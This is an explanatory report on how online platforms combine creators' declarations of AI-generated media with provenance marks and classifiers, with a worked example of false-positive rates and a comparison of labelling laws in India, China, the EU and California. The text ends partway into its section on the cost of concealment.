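# User declarations of AI-generated content, and the cost of errors when platforms check them

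## How declaration and detection work together

Many online platforms now ask people who upload a picture, video or recording to declare whether they made or altered it with AI. Some people lie and others misread the question, so the platforms also look for AI content by reading marks that AI tools leave in files and by running software that analyzes the content itself. India and China have written versions of this arrangement into law. Elsewhere, the large platforms have mostly built it voluntarily since 2024, chiefly for realistic images, video and audio, though a few sites, such as the writing platform Medium, also apply it to text.

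Platforms' checks miss some AI content and label some work made without AI as AI-generated. How often each error happens, and who bears the consequences, depends on how the platform combines these checks with users' declarations.

### From upload to appeal

YouTube's help page for creators, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, describes the platform's whole process. The upload form has an "AI use" field, where creators choose Yes or No. They must choose Yes when AI has generated or meaningfully altered content that looks real, such as a video of a fictional tornado heading for a real city. Beauty filters, captions and a unicorn ride through a fantasy world don't require a Yes. After a Yes, YouTube labels the video, but this does not limit its audience or the creator's right to earn money from it.

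If the creator taps No or skips the question, YouTube has to rely on its own checks. The easiest is to look for a provenance signal, meaning metadata, a signed content credential or an invisible watermark that an AI tool leaves in or with a file. YouTube automatically labels anything made with its own AI tools. It also labels files with C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin in a format maintained by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A provenance signal is good evidence, but its absence proves little because some AI content carries no identifying information, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, warns its users.

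For files without marks, the platform needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely a file is to be AI-generated based on the content itself. Pinterest built classifiers to catch AI images that have no obvious markers. The platform chooses a cut-off and flags any undeclared upload that scores above it, which means treating the upload as AI-generated. The platform also flags undeclared files that carry a provenance signal, without needing a score. People seldom review what the software picks out. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 large social platforms in spring 2025, and only Medium described having human reviewers do this.

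The consequences of a flag for the creator vary widely. On YouTube, the creator gets a notification and the video gets a label. The creator can usually remove the label by returning to the form and selecting No, unless the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools, contains C2PA metadata, or was labelled by a human reviewer. Creators who repeatedly fail to declare risk having their videos removed or being suspended from the programme that pays them. Being able to remove the label easily helps creators whose videos were wrongly flagged, but creators who lied can remove a correct label just as easily.

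Since 2 December 2026, Meta has reduced the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content that it detects. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), Instagram can remove such a post from Explore and recommendations, which may limit its audience to the account's existing followers. Meta may also warn the creator before publication that it has found AI-related signals. To restore a restricted post's reach, the creator can declare the content as AI-made or request a review, according to the passage of Meta's announcement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026).

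Meta states that adding the AI label does not itself reduce a post's reach. A photographer whose genuine picture Meta has flagged by mistake can therefore restore its distribution by falsely declaring that AI made it, or can ask for a review and wait. Some will surely choose the false declaration because it is quicker. Viewers then see a wrong label, and unless Meta keeps track of such cases, its figures will include them as correct detections.

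### Why each half needs the other

Without checks, a declaration rule rewards creators who lie. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) show this with a simple model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*. If a creator uses AI to make something of quality *v*, viewers who see an AI label value it at *fv*, where *f* is between 0 and 1. A creator who declares earns in proportion to *fv*, while one who hides the AI use earns in proportion to *v* if there is no detector. Hiding is therefore more profitable whenever viewers mark down labelled content. Detection makes hiding less attractive, because a creator who is caught suffers the same markdown, loses some of viewers' trust and faces any penalty the platform imposes. YouTube's and Meta's promises not to demote declared content remove one disadvantage of declaring, but they can't stop viewers from marking that content down.

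In the model, adding a declaration rule to detection always reduces the share of content that is AI-made and unlabelled, but it also always lowers creators' total profit. The lost profit probably understates the harm to creators, because Wu and colleagues assume that appeals clear every wrongly flagged human work at no cost. This assumption simplifies the algebra but leaves out the harm from wrongful flags, the error that matters most to people who used no AI.

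Detection without declarations has a different weakness, because the rules depend on facts that the file does not contain. YouTube exempts creators who clone their own voice for a voiceover, but requires a declaration when AI makes a real person appear to say something they never said. A classifier may correctly find synthetic speech in both cases, but only the uploader knows whose voice it is and whether that person agreed to the words. Similarly, creators do not have to declare using AI to extend the backdrop behind a car to simulate movement, but they must declare AI footage of a real place in a travel promotion. A question on the upload form leaves the judgement to the person who has the facts, though that person may also have a reason to answer wrongly.

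Self-reporting backed by audit is an old design, most familiar from income tax. The tax office compares the income a taxpayer declares with what employers and banks have reported, picks out returns that look odd, audits some of them and fines the people it catches. A provenance signal is roughly equivalent to the employer's report, and a classifier score to the score a tax office uses to choose whom to audit. But a tax inspector can demand invoices and bank statements and will often find the true figure, whereas a platform with nothing but a classifier score has only grounds for suspicion. Platforms nonetheless label, and in Meta's case restrict, as if the suspicion had been confirmed.

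### A thousand uploads

Uploads fall into four groups: AI-generated and declared, AI-generated and undeclared, human-made and undeclared, and human-made but declared as AI. Users may declare human-made content as AI out of caution, out of confusion or to get rid of a flag. The table follows 1,000 hypothetical uploads, 195 of them AI-generated, through the declaration and then the checks.

| | Declared as AI | Undeclared, flagged | Undeclared, not flagged | Total |
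|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 95 | 80 | 20 | 195 |
| Human-made | 5 | 40 | 760 | 805 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 780 | 1,000 |

The platform checks the 900 uploads without a declaration, which form the undeclared pool. The 40 human-made items that it flags are false positives, and the 20 AI-generated items that it does not flag are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items in the pool that the platform flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated items in the pool that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%.

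The chance that a particular flag is right is called precision, and it differs from both rates. Here it is 80 of 120, or 67%. One flag in three falls on a person who did nothing wrong, even though the checks wrongly flag only one human-made item in twenty. This happens because the base rate, the share of items that really are AI-generated, is low in the undeclared pool, at 100 in 900, or about 11%. Human-made items outnumber AI-generated ones eight to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many wrong flags.

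Declarations and flags together identify 175 of the 195 AI items. If nobody declared anything and the rates stayed the same, the platform would flag only 156 of them. The number of false positives would stay at about 40, because the platform cannot tell a truthful No from an untruthful one, so a truthful No does not protect anyone from a wrong flag. More honest declarations would also raise the share of flags that are wrong. If 50 of the 100 people hiding AI use began to declare it, the checks would catch 40 of the remaining 50 and still flag 40 human-made items, so half of all flags would be wrong.

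A platform can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers the detection rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 2%. Wrong flags fall from 40 to 16, misses double from 20 to 40, and precision rises to 79%. Which outcome is better depends on how much a wrong flag harms a creator and how much a miss harms everyone else.

### From labels on request to automatic labels

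The earliest rules on the big platforms relied mostly on users to declare AI content themselves. When YouTube introduced its declaration tool in March 2024, it made declaring compulsory for realistic AI content. *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* explains that YouTube put off penalties to give people time to adjust, so declaring was closer to voluntary in practice. YouTube also kept the right to add a label itself in some cases.

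Platforms next began to use marks in the files themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that on 9 May 2024 TikTok began to label images and videos automatically when they carried Content Credentials, the signed records built on the C2PA standard. Meta began labelling the same month, using industry-standard marks and users' declarations. Its "Made with AI" label was applied to pictures that people had only edited with AI tools, and Fast Company Middle East's *Meta's making a change to the way it labels AI* describes how the company renamed it "AI info". In September 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), Meta moved the label for merely edited content into a menu. The marks had accurately shown that the files had passed through an AI tool. The error came from treating "edited with AI" as "made by AI", and better classifiers would not have prevented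 it.

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports over 360 million labelled items that people viewed on Facebook, and over 330 million on Instagram, in 29 days of October 2024. Meta did not divide these totals into declarations and detections, so they don't show how many users declared truthfully.

Gao and colleagues found that by the spring of 2025, 14 of the 40 platforms they studied had rules on declaring AI content, though two of the 14 only encouraged it. Thirteen added labels automatically, nine described reading file marks and five described using classifiers. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal an AI label on human-made work. These counts reflect what platforms published, and practice may have differed, but it seems clear that automatic labelling spread well before ways to contest it.

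In 2026 the largest platforms routinely used detection alongside declarations. Since May, YouTube has labelled videos when its systems find significant photorealistic AI use and the creator has not specified whether they used AI, as described in its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. At the same time, it began letting creators correct wrong labels. Instagram also launched an optional "AI creator" label for accounts in May. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram later began limiting the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person but lack an account label. Meta's December rule then extended the duty to declare to photorealistic still images, which had previously been exempt, and made loss of recommendations a consequence of detection.

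### Who bears the errors

A false positive harms the creator, and the amount of harm depends more on the sanction than on the classifier. On YouTube, the creator gets an unwanted label, loses some credibility with viewers and spends a minute on a form. On Instagram, the post can lose most of its potential audience until the creator gives in or wins a review. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026) expects that wider enforcement could bring more false positives, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*.

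Appeals correct wrong labels but may not prevent new ones. 404 Media quotes a Pinterest user who won every appeal against the "AI modified" label but had it applied again to each new post. One forum complaint can't show how common this is, but it has a plausible explanation. A successful appeal corrects one label without changing the classifier, so a classifier that mistakes an artist's style for AI will make the same mistake on the next picture. The same few people would then be mislabeled repeatedly, which an average false-positive rate doesn't show.

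Misses mainly harm viewers, who take an invented event for a real one, and anyone whose face or voice appears in it. They also harm the users who declared their AI content. In the table, 95 people accepted a label and any resulting drop in how their content was valued, while 20 others posted AI content that looked like human work. Meta accepts that it cannot label all AI content, so some of this harm will persist.

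The platform pays for reviewers, and it loses trust when viewers catch AI content it missed or creators complain in public. Where the law holds the platform responsible for undeclared AI content, a missed case may harm it much more. A false positive does it very little direct harm unless the creator appeals or leaves.

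## What the law requires platforms to check

Few laws make a platform answerable for AI content that its users fail to declare. India's rules go furthest, requiring large platforms to collect a declaration from users, check it, and label synthetic content before it appears. Platforms in China must read the marks in a file and also label any other AI content they detect. European Union law puts most of its duties on the companies that build AI tools and the professionals who use them. A California law that will apply to platforms from January 2027 covers only provenance signals.

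### India: declare, verify, label

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified an amendment to the country's IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February. The IT Rules list what intermediaries, companies that host or carry other people's content, must do to keep their safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post. Rule 4(1A) requires only "significant social media intermediaries" to check users' declarations. These are platforms with more than five million registered users in India, according to Chambers' *India Tightens Oversight on AI Generated Content Under IT Rules* (2026).

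Before it displays an upload, such a platform must require the user to declare whether the content is "synthetically generated information". It must also use technical measures to verify the declaration, taking account of the content's nature, format and source. If the declaration or the verification confirms that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it clearly and prominently. These requirements appeared in the October 2025 draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), and the final rules largely reproduce them (Nanda, *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, 2026).

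A user's Yes is enough to require a label, so content that someone declares by mistake gets one too. After a No, the label depends on whether the platform's own check "confirms" that the content is synthetic, and the rule gives no score or error rate that counts as confirmation. Even the stricter cut-off in the earlier example left about one flag in five wrong, which is weak confirmation. The rule has no intermediate status for content that is probably synthetic, so the platform must either apply the full label or publish the upload as if it were genuine.

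Because the check comes before publication, it will have to be automatic for nearly all uploads. A platform could hold a doubtful upload until a person has reviewed it, but Nishith Desai Associates (2026), an Indian law firm, calls manual review at scale "operationally burdensome".

### What counts as synthetic in India

The ministry narrowed the definition between the draft and the final rules. The draft covered any information created or altered algorithmically so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which would have included a lot of ordinary text. The final definition covers only audio, images and video that appear real and depict a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

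The final rules also exempt good-faith editing that does not materially change the content, the preparation of documents and teaching materials that are not false records, and changes that only improve accessibility or quality. The ministry's frequently asked questions (FAQ), reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), list cropping, noise reduction, subtitles and face blurring as examples of what is not synthetic. A cloned voice and a realistic reconstruction of an event do count as synthetic.

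These exemptions protect many harmless uses, but they make the definition harder for platforms to apply correctly. A platform has to know whether software made or altered the content, whether the result passes for a real person or event, and whether an exemption applies. A classifier estimates only whether AI was involved. If a news photographer uses an AI tool to remove noise from a night-time picture, the classifier may be right that AI processed the file, but the label would still be wrong in law. Nishith Desai Associates expect similar trouble with satire and re-enactments, where viewers will disagree about what looks real.

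A classifier's accuracy at telling AI content from human work will therefore overstate its accuracy at deciding which uploads legally need a label. Fewer uploads need a label than involve AI, which lowers precision further.

### How much checking is "reasonable"

India's draft rules required platforms to verify declarations with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures". The final clause drops "reasonable", according to the text quoted in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), a critique by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence. On a strict reading, this removes a limit on what the ministry can demand. In practice the change probably matters little, because an explanatory note to the same rule still refers to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, and Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines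 and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government-backed information portal, still describes the duty as one to take reasonable and appropriate measures.

The FAQ doesn't settle what such measures are. In its example, the platform asks "AI-generated: Yes/No", verifies the answer with "metadata/detection signals" and labels the content if the answer is yes. The slash leaves open whether reading metadata is enough or whether a platform must also run a classifier. There is no required detection rate, no tolerable false-positive rate and no list of approved tools. The ministry also warns that the FAQ is not a legal document, so a platform that followed the example could cite it in court but couldn't be sure the court would accept it.

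The explanatory note is also ambiguous. The draft makes platforms responsible for using "reasonable and proportionate" technical means to check that users' declarations are correct and "to ensure" that no synthetic content appears without a declaration or label. If "reasonable and proportionate" applies to both duties, a platform that makes a reasonable effort complies even if it misses some content, but if it applies only to the first, every miss is a breach. Nanda and Nishith Desai Associates both take the lenient reading of the final version. That reading seems better, since no available check could catch everything.

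In the same amendment, the ministry also tightened Rule 4(4), which covers the screening of content more generally. The rule used to require large platforms to "endeavour to deploy" technology, and now requires them to deploy it. Nanda regards this as a shift from best efforts to a binding requirement, while the FAQ describes the new obligation as mandatory but proportionate.

### What happens when an Indian platform fails

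Under Rule 4(1A), a platform that knowingly permitted or promoted synthetic content in breach of the rules, or knowingly failed to act on it, counts as having failed to exercise due diligence. The rule sets no fine, but due diligence is a condition of safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, so the platform risks becoming liable for the content itself. That risk may affect its behaviour more than a fine would.

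A platform's protection then depends on what "knowingly" means. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules don't define the threshold or settle whether a platform could lose its protection over an accidental miss. Ignoring a high classifier score looks much more like knowledge than ignoring a low one, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them. A platform could try to avoid knowledge by running weak checks, but it would then risk breaching its duty to verify.

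Platforms do not breach the safe-harbour conditions when they remove synthetic content, or disable access to it, in compliance with the rules. The FAQ extends this to removals by automated tools. Nanda doubts that the ministry has the power to grant this protection. Section 79 protects intermediaries that do not select or modify what they transmit, and a platform that screens every upload is hard to describe that way. It is for the courts to decide whether a rule can preserve an immunity on terms that the parent Act seems to exclude.

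Rule 3(3) requires intermediaries that enable people to create or share synthetic content to use technical measures to prevent some kinds of it, rather than label them. These include sexual abuse material, forged documents and false depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive. A platform that detects a synthetic depiction of a real person or event must therefore judge whether it is likely to deceive before deciding whether to label or block it. If the platform mistakes a genuine recording of a protest for synthetic content, it would only add a label, but if it also judges the recording deceptive, it could block it. Users who post prohibited content may also lose their accounts, and the platform may disclose their identity to a victim who complains.

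The amendment also shortened several deadlines. Platforms have three hours to comply with a court or government order to remove unlawful content, down from 36. They have two hours to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation, down from 24, and seven days to resolve general complaints, down from 15. A missing label alone does not trigger any of these deadlines, but they apply when synthetic content is unlawful for some other reason. They leave platforms little time to find out whether a disputed video is real.

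WITNESS objects that the rules have no procedure for notifying users when a platform flags their genuine content, or for letting them challenge the decision. They could probably file a general complaint and wait up to seven days, a long delay for footage of breaking news.

### Later changes and court cases in India

MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected references to India's criminal statutes but did not change the duty to check.

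In April 2026 the ministry proposed that labels on visual content remain visible throughout. A related proposal would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories, guidelines and codes of practice as part of their due diligence. The ministry could then issue the missing definition of adequate checking without amending the rules. According to Chambers, two industry bodies, the Internet and Mobile Association of India and the Broadband India Forum, objected that this proposal would turn informal guidance into binding law and tie it to safe harbour.

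Two petitions before the Delhi High Court concern automated blocking. The legal news publisher LiveLaw (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the court had issued notice on the publisher's petition to restore two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, which had become unavailable in India. Later that month, a national secretary of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, challenged the legal mandate to identify and block content with automated tools. Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, reports that the petition accuses Meta of using the name and photographs of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords for blocking posts. Neither case concerns declarations or labels, but a ruling that the government cannot compel automated screening could weaken the verification duty, which depends on the same kind of tool.

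A separate case in the Gujarat High Court asks for more regulation of deepfakes. The Supreme Court has stayed the case while the central government seeks to have it transferred to the Supreme Court (Jain, 2026, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*).

### China: confirmed, possible, suspected

China's Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, whether or not the content looks real. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

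The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which AI services must write into a file's metadata. Under Article 6, a platform's treatment of an upload depends on the evidence it has:

| Evidence | What viewers learn from the label |
|---|---|
| The metadata contains an implicit label showing that the content is synthetic | The content is synthetic (confirmed) |
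| The platform finds no implicit label, but the user declares the content synthetic | The content may be synthetic (possible) |
| The platform finds no implicit label and has no declaration, but detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation | The content is suspected of being synthetic (suspected) |

Platforms must also provide a labelling function and remind users to declare. Under Article 10, users who publish AI content must do so.

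In India a user's declaration is enough to confirm that content is AI-generated, while in China it leads only to a "may be" label, even though users seldom have a reason to claim AI use falsely. The Chinese scheme gives more weight to a machine-written record than to the word of the person who made the content. If a classifier flagged a photographer's genuine picture and the platform had no other evidence, a Chinese platform would label it "suspected", while an Indian platform would have to state that it is synthetic. How much the softer wording helps depends on whether viewers notice the difference.

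Yu Yonghe, who heads the Network Management Technology Bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, has described platforms' own detection of AI content as optional. In an article published on 2 February 2026, he writes that the labelling system does "not impose mandatory requirements for platforms to detect" such content because platforms vary in their ability to recognise it. The system relies instead on a cheaper combination of users' declarations and platforms' identification of traces of AI generation. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates the article in full.

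The text of Article 6 largely supports Yu. Platforms must "verify whether the file metadata contains implicit labels". If a platform detects other traces, it must add a warning, but no clause requires it to look for them. The two English translations differ slightly on what happens after detection. In AGORA's version, the warning applies where the platform detects traces and the content "can be identified" as suspected synthetic content, which seems to leave room for judgement. In the translation by the international law firm Sidley, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), content with such traces "shall be identified" as suspected, which gives a platform less freedom to ignore a weak result.

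Taken literally, this arrangement rewards platforms for looking less, because a classifier's findings create a duty that a platform without a classifier never has. Yu's article is an official's explanation and does not bind courts or other regulators. Yu also promises continued inspections and strict treatment of platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems, so a large platform that found almost nothing might still attract attention.

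Yu reports that Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Weibo and other major platforms added prominent labels to more than 220 million items in the first four months. The total isn't divided into confirmed, possible and suspected items, so it doesn't show how much the platforms rely on their own detection.

In all three situations the platform must also write information about the content and about itself into the file's metadata. The metadata may therefore pass a mistaken suspicion on to the next platform, which must read it. The Measures contain no appeal procedure, but Article 10 forbids harming others' lawful interests through improper labelling, and a Beijing court has ruled in one case of wrongly flagged content.

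Article 13 assigns violations to the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities, which handle them under existing laws. It sets no amount for fines and does not mention safe harbour. Article 6 does not specify whether platforms must carry out the checks before or after publication.

### The European Union: duties on makers and professional users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems rather than on platforms. Providers of generative AI systems must mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system, must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose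 AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A company advertising with a synthetic spokesperson has to disclose it, while a teenager who posts a fake video of a flood for fun does not, at least under this Act. Creators who earn money from their posts probably count as professionals, though platforms will have difficulty telling professional from personal use.

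Article 50 does not require a platform to ask users for declarations, or to check them, merely because it hosts their uploads. The platform has duties only for AI tools that it offers or uses itself. PPC Land's *Article 50 fines hit 3% turnover* (2026) reports that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These fines apply to providers and deployers who break their own obligations.

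A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers hosting. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These "may include" the measures listed in Article 35, one of which is to mark realistic generated or manipulated images, audio and video prominently and give users an easy way to indicate such content. This is close to India's combination of declaration and label, but platforms don't have to adopt it. They could in principle choose other measures and defend them as effective, though the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover if it finds their response to the risk inadequate.

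Article 8 of the same Act rules out any general obligation on platforms to monitor what they host, so a European copy of India's duty to verify every upload would face an obvious legal objection. The Act gives users some protection against mistakes by requiring platforms to state their reasons when they remove or demote a post, and requiring all but the smallest to offer an internal complaint procedure.

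### California and the rest of the United States

California's AB 853, which amends the state's AI Transparency Act, requires large online platforms to detect, from 1 January 2027, whether content carries provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. These platforms are social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must let users see whether the data reliably shows that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it. Where technically feasible, they may not knowingly remove the data. The penalty is 5,000 dollars per violation.

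AB 853 requires neither declarations nor classifiers. A platform meets its duty to check if it reads any marks correctly, even if it misses a deepfake that has none. False positives should be rare, and most will come from marks that are inaccurate or that people misread, as happened with Meta's "Made with AI" label. But the check misses any file whose mark was removed before upload.

Such a law works only if AI tools leave marks that platforms can read. The Californian Act requires large providers of AI generators to embed these marks, and China has a mandatory national standard for metadata. India's rules also call for permanent metadata where technically feasible, but WITNESS criticises them for not requiring a common format. Without one, a platform may be unable to read another company's marks and have to rely more on classifiers.

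The United States has no comprehensive federal law that requires deepfake labels. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. It covers both real and AI-generated images, so platforms have to match reported images but do not have to determine how they were made.

### The duties side by side

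| Law | Who declares or discloses | What the platform must check | Before or after publication | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT Rules, rule 4(1A) | Every uploader on platforms with over five million registered users | Whether the declaration is accurate, using "appropriate" technical measures | Before | A knowing failure counts as a lack of due diligence and puts safe harbour at risk |
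| China, labelling Measures | Users who publish AI content | Metadata in every case; other traces lead to a label if the platform detects them | Not specified | Authorities act under existing laws; the Measures set no fine |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users, for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Nothing, for content it merely hosts | Not applicable | Fines on providers and deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
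| EU, Digital Services Act | Users, if the platform chooses to offer a declaration tool | No fixed check; very large platforms must reduce systemic risks, and marking is one option | Not specified | Fines of up to 6% of turnover for inadequate measures |
| California, AB 853, from January 2027 | Nobody | Standard provenance data in or attached to the content | Not specified | $5,000 per violation |

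## Getting users to declare truthfully

A declaration is useful only if the uploader understands the question and has a reason to answer it honestly. Neither condition holds reliably. The big platforms ask different questions about the same upload, and on some of them a creator can hide AI use and declare it only if the platform notices.

### The question on the upload form

YouTube requires creators to declare AI use in four cases: when it makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, generates a realistic scene that never occurred, or creates music that is the main focus of the video.

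TikTok users must declare AI-generated content that shows realistic-looking people or scenes. According to *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), this rule also applies to edits made without AI if they show people saying or doing something they didn't, or make people unrecognizable.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026 for an audit of AI labels. At the time, Instagram required a label on "photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio" that was digitally generated or altered, "including with AI". X offered creators a label but didn't require them to use it, although it bans some kinds of manipulated media. Instagram's rule has covered still images since December, and it now depends on whether users could reasonably mistake the content for an authentic recording, according to *Instagram to stop recommending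 realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026).

These differences matter for quite ordinary uploads. In the table, Instagram's answers on voices come from examples that Meta published before the December change.

| Upload | YouTube | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration in a clone of the uploader's own voice | No declaration | Declare, because the audio mimics a real person | Declare |
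| Narration in a generic synthetic voice | Not listed | No declaration | Declare if it sounds realistic |
| A person erased from the background with AI | Declare if the edit could mislead viewers | Declare if the edit misleads viewers | Declare unless the edit is minor |
| A photorealistic AI still image | No declaration if it is only a thumbnail | Declare | Declare since 2 December 2026 |

A creator who narrates a clip in a cloned version of their own voice and posts it to all three sites should answer No on YouTube and Yes on the other two. A creator who gives the same answer on every site will make at least one false declaration, even with no intent to deceive.

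Platforms can also learn more from a Yes/No question than from a switch. TikTok creators turn on a switch to declare AI content, so a switch left off could mean that they used no AI, forgot, or preferred not to say. YouTube's Yes/No question separates a denial from no answer, a distinction that YouTube already uses for its automatic labels. A false No is better evidence of concealment than a blank, so asking for an explicit answer would help a platform that wants to punish only deliberate concealment.

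### Partial edits and honest disagreement

Content that is partly AI-made causes most of the trouble. When TikTok first asked creators to declare AI use, one of its main difficulties was deciding how much should require a declaration, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that what matters is whether AI materially changes what the content communicates, and gives beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline cases.

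An honest creator who erases a stranger from a holiday video could defend either declaring the edit or not declaring it. YouTube exempts edits that are "primarily aesthetic" but requires a declaration for altered footage of a real place, and the video fits both descriptions. TikTok would treat the edit as a minor clean-up that needs no declaration. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise them, class removing objects as a change that affects substance, like face modification and unlike cropping or colour adjustment.

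Researchers who study this material also disagree about how to label it. Three of the audit's researchers sorted 500 posts using a written codebook that they had refined over several rounds. On the 450 posts that two of them coded independently, their agreement on the main labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers had to work out from the picture alone whether AI was involved, which an uploader already knows. But an uploader must also judge whether the result would pass as real, and the researchers agreed only moderately on some parts of that judgement.

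An honest mistake and a lie both leave AI-generated content recorded as undeclared, but they call for different remedies. A clearer question helps only users who misread the form. A heavier penalty deters liars but also punishes users who made a mistake.

Platforms could make the question clearer by offering more than two answers. The draft EU code of practice that Sekwenz analyses has separate icons for content that AI generated entirely and for existing content that AI modified. Meta made a similar distinction in 2024, when it moved the label for edited pictures into a menu. More answers would help a photographer who used one AI tool on a genuine picture. But someone hiding a fully synthetic video could then claim that AI had only modified it, and a classifier that only estimates whether AI was involved could not detect the lie.

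### How many people declare

Platforms publish little about how many AI uploads their users declare, so most of the evidence comes from outside audits. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts by searching for keywords on politics, conflict, disasters and AI. In this sample, creators had applied 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. The researchers could not obtain the equivalent figures for X or YouTube.

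These percentages cover only labelled posts, so they leave out AI posts that nobody labelled. They also fall when a platform gets better at labelling automatically, even if creators are as honest as before.

Audits from 2025, which Rijsbosch and colleagues review, come closer to a true declaration rate. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, studied TikTok accounts that post AI content in bulk with automated tools. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI use in the caption of another 12%, so they declared about four posts in ten at a time when TikTok itself had labelled only 1%. An earlier AI Forensics audit found labels or AI hashtags on about half of the AI content in TikTok search results and less than a quarter of that on Instagram. Creators had applied most of them.

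Kuipers looked at posts whose creators had used AI hashtags and found platform labels on 52% of the YouTube Shorts and 38% of the TikTok videos. Because these creators had already disclosed the AI use in their hashtags, the missing labels look more like carelessness, or reluctance to carry a prominent label, than an attempt to deceive.

In the 2026 audit's hand-checked sample, 58% of AI posts carried a label or some other visible disclosure. If creators applied about 40% of these disclosures, they declared roughly 23% of AI posts. This estimate is probably too high for ordinary AI content, because the sample included searches for AI keywords, where labels are much more common. It could be too low for Instagram, where the researchers couldn't tell when a creator and the platform had both labelled a post.

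Users declare AI-generated content least often where a false impression matters most. Of the 43 deepfakes that the audit found through searches on subjects such as war, floods and elections, only one had a caption mentioning AI. A study of X by Chrysidis and colleagues, which the audit also reviews, covered five years of posts with community notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts. About 11% of the notes referred to AI generation, but only 1% of the posts' captions mentioned AI. Although these posts don't represent everything people upload, they are a fair sample of the content that declaration rules are meant for.

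### What a label costs the creator

Two studies published in 2026, one by Carney, Riveros and Tully and the other by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, report that engagement can decline when content carries an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this could discourage creators from disclosing AI use.

Wu and colleagues review older experiments with similar results. In 2019, Luo and colleagues found that customers responded to a chatbot sales agent much as they did to a human one, but bought significantly less once they learned it was a chatbot. Yin and colleagues found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard, but less so when a label revealed the source. However, Schanke and colleagues studied voice cloning and found that disclosure doesn't always reduce trust.

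None of this gives a figure that a platform could apply to its own creators, and the loss surely varies by genre. A label probably does little harm to an animator but a lot to a travel photographer. Recommendation systems also generally favour posts that hold viewers' attention, so if viewers skip labelled posts, those posts are likely to reach fewer people even if the platform doesn't choose to demote them.

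Labels may also give users more to gain from hiding their use of AI. Several studies that the audit cites found that labelling some AI content can increase people's belief in misleading AI content without a label. If viewers learn to expect a label on all AI content, they will more readily believe that an unlabelled fake is real, and every honest declaration strengthens that expectation.

### What concealment costs

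YouTube reserves removal and suspension for creators who "consistently" fail to declare. For a first offence, the worst likely outcome is the label the creator was trying to avoid.

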